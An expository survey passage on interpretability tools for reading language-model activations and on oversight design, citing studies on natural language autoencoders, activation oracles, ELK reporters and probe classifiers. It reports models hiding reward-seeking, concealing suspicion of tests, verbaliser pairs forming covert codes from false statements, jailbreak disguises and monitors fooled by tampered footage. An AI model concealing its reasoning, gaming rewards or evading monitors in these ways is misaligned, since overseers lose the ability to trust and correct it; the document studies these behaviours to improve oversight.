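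In May 2026, Anthropic published an autoencoder that uses English text where a sparse autoencoder uses a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the studied model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation:

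1. The researchers insert h, suitably scaled, into the verbaliser's prompt, in the place where the numbers for one token would normally go.
2. The verbaliser writes an explanation z of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z without seeing h. A linear map, plus a constant, turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

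Training minimises the average squared error of that estimate,

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor and the average runs over activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

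FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation from a later layer as input, so the researchers began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. Then they trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

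### What keeps the text readable

L does not require the text to be true or readable by people. If the verbaliser replaced every word with another according to a fixed code and the reconstructor reversed the code, the loss would be the same, as it would for any invertible rewriting. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

The warm start keeps the text readable by starting training from ordinary English, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting from its starting behaviour. The text that passes between the two halves of the reader model is therefore subject to the same conflict between readable and useful codes.

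The safeguards work only partly, and writing quality still declined steadily during training. Some of this decline was avoidable, since informal experiments with a simpler reward formula gave much better writing at the same FVE, though training was slower. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found more writing defects and more unsupported details with the standard training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

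Better reconstruction doesn't always make the explanations more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on the open model Qwen3-8B and tested them on auditing tasks. Every score improved in the first 100 training steps. By step 500, reconstruction had improved further, but the explanations revealed less about how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. Details that matter to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so training can replace them with others that contribute more.

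Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the text.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a kind of code that such tests could miss. He generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so he knew exactly what each one contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor came to rely on false statements. The verbaliser might name the wrong object, but always in a way that helped the reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor made much less use of the false statements, but still used the true ones. Paraphrasing would preserve most of this code because it restates the false statements. Dingeto saw the same pattern in Pythia-160M,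 but did not test frontier models.

### Tests on Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the "grab it" couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's explanation already mentioned a rabbit, as the SAE features had. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the scaled difference between the results to the model's activation. This steering worked about half the time, with the new line usually ending in "mouse" or "house". Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

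Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt implied that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The behaviour was fragile, though, and did not appear in the public version of the model.

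Reading the explanations also helped to find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before the answer began. In one case, they mentioned Russian before the prompt's most obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected the training data, and later found examples in it with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. This is strong evidence because the researchers confirmed their suspicion in the training data itself, not just from the activations.

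For the auditing benchmark, researchers deliberately misaligned a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model, and passed if it established that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could pass without access to the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help.

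This result has some limits. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained traces of the invented documents. The output of an autoencoder fitted to a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which included the documents, found them easily without a verbaliser.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. In a scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail an engineer, one explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted a response if any of its explanations indicated awareness of a test. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.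 The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%.

No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the rate moved as expected. It generally fell when they made prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away. But in the blackmail scenario, the explanations revealed awareness less often than the model's own words did, so an explanation that doesn't mention awareness is weak evidence that the model was unaware.

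Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations contain information that a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given explanations of its activations than when given the text itself. The activations evidently held this information in a form the model couldn't easily put into words.

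### Invented details

Explanations often contain confabulations, which are plausible details that the reader has made up. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation claimed that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discount claims in several ways:

- They trust themes more than names, quotations and other specifics.
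- They trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens.
- They compare claims about the input with the input itself.
- They treat claims about the model's reasoning as hypotheses to test by other methods.

The first two rules are based on claims about the input, where the researchers could count the errors. Nobody knows how well these rules work for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the claims an overseer needs most.

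The reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether individual claims are true. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones on average, but the effect was noisy. When Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B to a false alternative, the reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of them. The true share may be higher, because his method has low sensitivity. But the reconstruction also held up when he paraphrased the text and became much worse when he masked the content words, so the score mainly reflects the gist of the text.

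Probes also recovered specific facts from Qwen's activations much less accurately than the gist, and Dingeto concludes that the activations lack most of these facts. But the facts may be present in a form his probes couldn't decode, since he also found that the model's output layer could use such details to predict the next token.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Successfully reconstructing the activation from the sentence shows only that the sentence contains enough information.

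Rewarding a verbaliser for true claims can make its descriptions less informative. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the verbaliser learned to hedge. Given an announcement by a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary verbaliser wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one rewarded for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation". Adding the reward only for a short final phase worked better, making claims about the text substantially more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness.

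### Readers that answer questions

In LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, researchers give a model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and collect its activations during a conversation. Because they wrote the instruction, they know the correct answers to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and can train a second model to answer them from the activations.

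Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a more general reader by adding yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the tokens just before or after the activations. The oracle receives a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

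The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

An oracle can appear to extract information held inside a model when it only reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. Researchers call this text inversion. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly answered questions about things like the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. The oracles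 therefore recovered some facts that were not in the text, but missed most of them.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that published oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong and confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. Text inversion explained many of their apparent successes.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the LatentQA training data. Many of its questions are about details that are probably hard to recover from the activations, so training encourages guessing. The researchers wrote new questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, chosen so that the text so far would not reveal the answer. Training on these questions improved the oracles' benchmark score more than any other single change, but they still made things up frequently.

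They also found that accuracy, the usual score, can understate how well oracles distinguish "yes" cases from "no" cases. On a test for flattery in reasoning traces, an oracle was only 50% accurate because Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. But it usually favored "no" less strongly when the right answer was "yes", so its AUC was 0.83.

The oracle may also guess an answer from the question, such as "yes" when someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbaliser's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence. An unprompted mention also doesn't require the overseer to think of the question. Another problem is that, with known answers, a reader could learn to report what people would believe instead of what the model represents. The next section discusses this problem.

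### A reader with a sparse bottleneck

A verbaliser or oracle doesn't show which part of the activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this partly visible by passing the activation through a short list of concepts. At each token, an encoder turns the activation a into

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b).

The matrix W_enc scores 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores, and W_emb converts these into a′, the decoder's input. The decoder is a language model that answers questions using a′, without access to the original activation a. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

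Huang and colleagues first trained both parts to use the activations of another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how web texts continue. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its users. With enough training, the decoder did about as well on new questions of this kind as a LatentQA reader with access to the whole activation.

On harder tasks, the bottleneck sometimes reduced performance. Huang and colleagues tested whether methods for reading activations could detect that a jailbreak was about to make Llama give dangerous instructions. When the jailbreak disguised the request as a dream, the decoder succeeded half the time, and every other method succeeded less than 30% of the time. When the jailbreak hid the request in a word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, because the activation contained relevant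 information that the 16 concepts had left out.

An overseer can use the concepts to check what the decoder's answer drew on. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts". Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence because a separate process produced the description. However, the decoder received the same concepts as input, and the description also covers full stops and references to future events. The match helps explain the decoder's answer, but it is weak evidence about why Llama refused.

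The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's output sometimes mentioned dates when it was asked what the model was considering. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error, so dates did influence the answer.

### Costs and checks

| Reader | What it can miss | Reported training cost | Ways to check a claim |
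|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Facts that help reconstruction little | 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips for a model with 27 billion parameters, after the warm start | Look for repetition across tokens, compare with the input, edit the text and steer |
| Activation oracle | Anything nobody asks about | 10 hours on one H100 for 8 billion parameters | Rephrase the question, sample several answers |
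| Predictive concept decoder | Facts outside the active concepts | 72 million tokens of web text, then question training | Inspect the active concepts |

All of these models can also miss information absent from the layers and tokens they read. Bazzani and Mossing found that an autoencoder that reads many layers recovered some secret words that an autoencoder that reads a single layer often missed.

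A natural language autoencoder takes a lot of compute to run because it writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of explanations by first averaging the activations over a stretch of text. Averaging made it easier to detect facts the model had invented, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because the clearest sign of them was at a single token.

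Asking an oracle the same question several times can filter out guesses. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each secret word and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter.

Dingeto's solution is to train the studied model with simple added heads that predict chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts readable by a linear probe. On Pythia-160M, doing this for 64 chosen words raised the model's prediction loss by 0.010 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The verbaliser's statements about the words were still true only 44% of the time, up from 6%, but a separate probe could tell the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.96. The probe can check only facts that someone chose in advance, and a fact it finds may have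 no effect on what the model does.

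## One shared representation or a separate inspection head

Most of the readers in the previous section leave the studied model unchanged, but Dingeto's added heads change it so that chosen facts stay readable. Anyone building a system that people must oversee can similarly choose to train one representation for both the task and the overseer, attach a reader to whatever representation the task produced, or give the reader some extra code of its own.

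### Three objectives

As before, h computes the representation from the input x, and c is the task head. Let r be the inspection head. L_task measures the error in the task output, and L_insp measures how far r's output is from what the overseer needs to know.

| Design | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Shared | L_task(c(h(x))) + λ · L_insp(r(h(x))), adjusting h, c and r together |
| Separate | L_task(c(h(x))) first, then L_insp(r(h(x))) with h fixed |
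| Layered | L_task(c(h(x))) + λ · L_insp(r(h(x), e(x))), where only the reader receives the extra code e(x) |

In the shared design, λ is the increase in task loss a designer will accept to reduce the inspection loss by one unit. Joint training of a concept bottleneck works this way, but the task head receives only the concept scores. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* describes another version, in which a sparse autoencoder trains alongside the model and its reconstruction error is part of the loss. This pushes the model towards activations that the autoencoder can reconstruct.

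Natural language autoencoders, the solver with its translator, and the bridges from a dense model to a sparse one all use the separate design. In a layered design, the designer can train everything at once, or train h for the task, freeze it, and add e afterwards.

### Two quantities and one number

Suppose a and b are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The task needs (a + b)/√2, the overseer needs a, and the representation can hold only one number. Up to scaling, every linear code has the form

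z = a · cos θ + b · sin θ.

A linear head on z can explain (1 + sin 2θ)/2 of the variance in the task's target and (1 + cos 2θ)/2 of the variance in a. As θ varies, these two shares trace the frontier from the first section, where the code was a + t·b. If each loss is the share of variance left unexplained, shared training converges to the θ where tan 2θ = 1/λ.

| Design | Code | Task | Overseer |
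|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.71a + 0.71b | 100% | 50% |
| Shared, λ = 0.1 | 0.74a + 0.67b | 99.8% | 55% |
| Shared, λ = 1 | 0.92a + 0.38b | 85% | 85% |
| Layered | 0.71a + 0.71b, plus 0.71a − 0.71b for the reader | 100% | 100% |

The separate head can't exceed 50%, however long it trains. If a and b have the same distribution, a nonlinear head does no better, because the sum doesn't show which of the two contributed more, so the best guess for a is always half of a + b.

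With λ = 0.1, the overseer gains 5 percentage points and task performance falls by only a quarter of a point. The task loss is flat at the task's best setting, so a small move away from that setting barely raises it. Dingeto's results fit this loosely, since only his larger set of readable words measurably hurt the model's predictions.

The second number in the layered design only has to supply what the first, the sum, leaves out. It can be (a − b)/2, the part of a that the sum doesn't predict. Storing a itself would also work, but (a − b)/2 has half the variance, so for normally distributed quantities it takes 0.5 fewer bits to store at the same precision.

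If the task's own representation had room for two numbers, (a, b) would suit both the task and the people inspecting it, and no choice would be needed. The case for sharing one representation depends heavily on how often real problems allow this.

### Sharing, and the many good models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they often are. She wants designers to choose a readable model from the start by minimising

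(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (size of the model),

where size might be the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to improve accuracy by a full percentage point to earn its place.

One of her examples predicts whether someone released from jail will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use, takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm that minimises an objective of this kind produced a model that predicts arrest in just three cases:

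- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct predictions and of false alarms.

She explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about as well as the best one. If this set is large, it probably contains a readable model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple one. If the set of good models has room for four balls of radius δ that don't overlap, each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least four simple models that predict well.

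They illustrate this with a 23-variable dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, used to predict who will default on a loan. The organisers of a 2018 competition had expected entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Across seven methods, accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for a readable additive model, with a neural network at 72.2%. Most of these figures are uncertain by about two points either way. A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

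The models also worked differently inside, even though both performed well. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, the boosted-tree model's loss rose by 18% and the additive model's by 1%.

They trace the effect to noise. When the outcome is partly random, as with loan defaults, a finite dataset can't distinguish the best model from many slightly different ones, and complex models overfit. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) concedes that the argument may not hold to the same extent without noise. She counts computer vision and language as fields without this noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and notes that very complex networks dominate both.

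Language doesn't fit that category well. Several words can usually follow a given text, so next-word prediction is noisy in her sense. But language models train on so much text that developers can still measure small differences between them, which probably shrinks the set of equally good models. I would not expect that set to contain a rule list. The invertible rewritings in the first section guarantee a huge number of networks with identical behaviour, but not that any of them is readable or that training can find a readable one.

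Attempts to find readable networks have had mixed results. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) describes a network that detects phase transitions in data from quantum simulators. Raising a sparsity penalty removed the network's more complex branches with essentially no loss in the quality of its predictions. The physics data are noisy, as Rudin's theory requires. Among language models, Steerling-8B lost little by adding its concept layer, and Madsen and colleagues project that the layer would take up less than 1% of the parameters at the largest scales. However, Steerling-8B can also rely on an unlabelled part. OpenAI's weight-sparse models have no such part, and they needed far more computation than usual.

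### Reading what the model uses

The other argument for sharing is that people read the same numbers the model computes with, which holds whether or not sharing improves accuracy. A separate approximation can mislead them about what the model uses. Rudin gives the example of journalists at ProPublica, who approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation that uses race can predict COMPAS scores well even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

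She goes further and argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. This argument is sound for explanations of a whole model but weaker against an inspection head that reports one fact. For example, if the representation is (a + b, a − b), a head that computes half the sum of the coordinates reports a exactly, but nobody would propose running the task on that head instead. An explanation that matches the model perfectly may also be too slow to replace it.

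Readable models can also improve performance on the task. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team correct faults in the data, which helped much more than changing the algorithm.

Sharing a representation has these benefits only if its labels are accurate. Rudin's rule lists meet this condition because their inputs are recorded facts such as age. A network has to learn its concepts, and the values it labels with a concept's name can also encode other information, a problem known as leakage.

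### Cheap heads on an existing model

A separate inspection head doesn't affect task performance, because the task's weights don't change. An overseer can replace the head, or add one for a new question, without retraining the model. Training also doesn't push the task representation to suit a particular reader.

A small head may not work well on a representation trained for another purpose. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by trying to detect prompts meant to extract instructions for biological weapons from a model. Running a separate classifier for this takes a lot of computation. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computation.

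Every detector was trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were harmful, and many were disguised by ciphers, translation or jailbreak templates. The tests included disguises missing from the training data and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. The score measures how many harmful prompts a detector catches when it is allowed to wrongly flag between 0.1% and 10% of harmless ones.

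| Detector | Added computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | about 4% | level with a separate classifier costing 25% |
| Linear probe, moving average over tokens | about 0.1% | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe, plain average over tokens | about 0.1% | below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

The costs of the three heads are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

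The two probes differ only in how they combine tokens. The better one scores each token separately, updates a running value

m_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · m_{t−1},

and reports the highest m it reaches. If ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, m climbs to 0.999, while the plain average of the scores is 0.01. A long harmless text can therefore drown out a short dangerous passage in the plain average.

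Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. The large model apparently already computed most of what was needed to recognise dangerous requests, and the head only had to use the result. The retrained layer also did better on new kinds of prompt than its loss on familiar ones suggested. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the size of the underlying model.

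An inspection head that uses little compute, such as a probe, can also screen prompts for a larger classifier. Suppose the classifier is as large as the model, and the probe uses 0.1% as much compute and passes on 5% of harmless prompts. Together they use about 5% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every prompt. In tests, two-stage systems cut compute more than tenfold with little loss in detection.

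Cunningham and colleagues considered the shared design, in which the main model itself would be trained to classify prompts. They preferred a separate branch because training the main model this way might affect its performance, make it difficult to patch later, and further complicate an already complicated training process. These are engineering reasons, and the researchers did not measure the side effects.

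They also warn that nobody had attacked these heads directly; the prompts they used were written to attack other classifiers. A head inside the model might be easier to fool than a separate one, since an attack on the model also affects the head's input.

The result supports separate heads for questions that can already be answered from the task representation. It provides little evidence about facts discarded from that representation, such as the missing half of *a*. The labels were also easy to get because the researchers had generated the harmful prompts themselves.

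### A reporter trained by people who can be fooled

Getting correct labels is much harder when the model has worked out something that its overseers haven't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed a good outcome whatever was happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict the footage, but people watching the footage can't see it.

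Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond. Overseers attach an inspection head, called a reporter, to the predictor. They train the reporter to answer whether the diamond is safe, using cases where they are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter fit that training data. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that.

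| Case | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond in place | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond in place | Stolen | Safe |

If training covers only the first two cases, both reporters have zero loss, so the objective doesn't favour the translator. If the training data includes a few faked cases, people label them "safe", which gives the human simulator the lower loss, and more data of the same kind makes this worse.

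In this story, the predictor's representation contains information about the theft, and a suitable head could extract it, but the training signal doesn't pick out that head. According to *ARC's first technical report* (Alignment Research Center), the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. If the two models represent the world very differently, the translation may be long and complicated, and predicting a person's answer may be easier to learn.

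The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of situations with identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. This reward isn't enough by itself, since a reporter's answers could vary with something other than the diamond.

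Another approach is to create cases where the researchers know the truth but an observer wouldn't. Activation oracles were tested this way, on models with secrets the researchers had planted. An oracle's success on these models is evidence that it isn't a pure human simulator, but weaker evidence that it can report thoughts nobody planted.

Two recent proposals change the model that does the reporting. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and labels which kind is in use, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model extrapolating beyond the evaluators used in training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states, instead of training an outside decoder. It cites evidence that models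 explain their own computations better than other models do. But keeping two personas in one set of weights may be difficult, and a separately trained copy of the model could also read the activations.

There is some reason to hope that the information inspectors need is present in the model's activations. *Split Personality Training* also cites work in which researchers trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, and linear probes recovered the right answers from the activations.

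A shared representation can have the same problem. If people label a coordinate "diamond safe" and train it on their judgements, it may come to mean "diamond looks safe". Training on the task helps only if good performance depends on whether the diamond is actually safe and the model has to get that information from the coordinate.

### Training on what the reader finds

Alignment researchers disagree about whether developers should use an inspection head during training as well as afterwards. Comparing two training objectives makes the disagreement clearer. The shared objective above adds L_insp, which is lowest when the reader's output is correct. Another objective adds a penalty whenever the reader flags something unwanted, such as deception, so the penalty is lowest when the reader flags nothing.

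An inspection signal may stop being informative once it is used as a training target. Some researchers conclude that developers should keep such signals out of training and use them only to check the finished model.

Others think a blanket ban goes too far, and point to human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. Part of the brain therefore seems to read a learned model of the world and turn the result into a reward. On this account, this works because the reward changes what people want without directly changing what they believe. An AI system built this way would use the inspection signal to update the part that chooses actions, but not the part that predicts the world.

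The analogy corresponds to a real design option, but today's language models aren't built with separate parts for beliefs and desires. Nobody knows whether such a division can be found or created without losing performance. Supporters present the idea as a research direction, not a method ready for use.

A more modest approach is to leave the inspection tool's output out of the training loss. Developers can trace what the tool finds back to the training data, as Anthropic's researchers did when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Correcting the data fixes the fault itself, without rewarding the model based on the tool's output. Separate heads suit this approach because developers can fit a new one after training.

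### Images for machines, with more for people

Image compression researchers are already working on layered designs. Software analyzes most traffic and security footage, and a person looks only occasionally, perhaps after an accident. *Scalable Image Coding for Humans and Machines* (Choi and Bajić, 2021) describes a codec (a program that compresses and restores images) built for this situation. A network turns each image into 192 channels of numbers. The first 128 form a base layer, which is enough to detect objects. The other 64 form an enhancement layer, and a decoder uses all 192 to restore the picture for a person.

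They trained both layers together to minimise

bits + λ · [ error in the restored image + γ · error in the detector's features ].

Only the base layer feeds the detector, so the last term pushes the information the detector needs into that layer. At equal detection accuracy, the base layer used 37% to 48% fewer bits than six existing codecs. A version with three layers, for detecting objects, outlining them and viewing the image, saved 70% to 79% of the bits on detection and outlining.

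Restoring the image for people to view took about 4% more bits than with the single-layer codec that Choi and Bajić had started from. The three-layer version took about 24% more. The increase was partly because the enhancement layer duplicated some of the information about the objects.

Foroutan, Harell and colleagues (2023), in *Base Layer Efficiency in Scalable Human-Machine Coding*, found waste in the base layer too. A feature that matters only to human viewers, such as the texture of grass, adds the same number of bits and improves the picture equally in either layer, because the decoder uses both. The joint objective therefore doesn't favor keeping the feature out of the base.

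They therefore trained the base for the machine task alone, froze it, and trained a second codec to compress the difference between the original image and a rough preview made from the base.

| Machine task (and model) | Base layer, compared with joint training | Total for human viewing, compared with a single-layer codec |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects (YOLOv3) | 42% fewer bits | 29% more bits |
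| Detecting objects (Faster R-CNN) | 37% fewer | 71% more |
| Outlining objects (Mask R-CNN) | 19% fewer | 93% more |

Putting the task first made the task code better and the reader's code considerably worse. Which to prefer depends on how often someone looks. If R is the size of an ordinary file and people view a share f of the images, the average relative size is

(R_base + f · R_extra) / R.

If the base layer is half the size of an ordinary file and the extra layer is 80% of the size of that file, layering saves bits as long as people view fewer than 62.5% of the images. Foroutan and colleagues estimate the limits for their three systems at 59%, 34% and 17%. *Scalable Video Coding for Humans and Machines* (2022) puts the limit for a layered video codec at 30% when the alternative is VVC, a recent video standard.

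A more recent method uses fewer bits to produce an image for people to view. Tatsumi, Zeng and Watanabe (2025), in *Explicit Residual-Based Scalable Image Coding for Humans and Machines*, start from a fixed machine codec that keeps the outlines of objects and drops their textures, including most details of faces. Recognition accuracy stays the same because they don't change that codec. Compressing the pixel difference between its output and the original took 26% to 30% fewer bits than an earlier layered method, in which the second codec had to learn what was missing.

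Some of the loss may be unavoidable. Information theorists have worked out which kinds of data allow a coarse description and its refinement to both be as short as possible. *On Quantizer Design to Exploit Common Information in Layered Coding* (2018) explains that the two layers can't both be optimal for other kinds of data. *Training-Free Continuous Bitrate Control for Scalable Image Coding for Humans and Machines* (2026) likewise finds that the best division of bits between the layers depends on the objective.

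For AI oversight, the simplest extra layer is often a stored copy of the input. With a log of the prompt, an overseer can recover any fact about it that the representation dropped, and the log requires only storage. But oversight is a harder problem than the one the codecs solve. A person who opens the enhancement layer wants to see what the camera recorded, so the grass is worth restoring even though the detector never used it. An overseer usually wants to know how the model interpreted the scene, and an extra code can supply an accurate fact that played no part in the model's decision.
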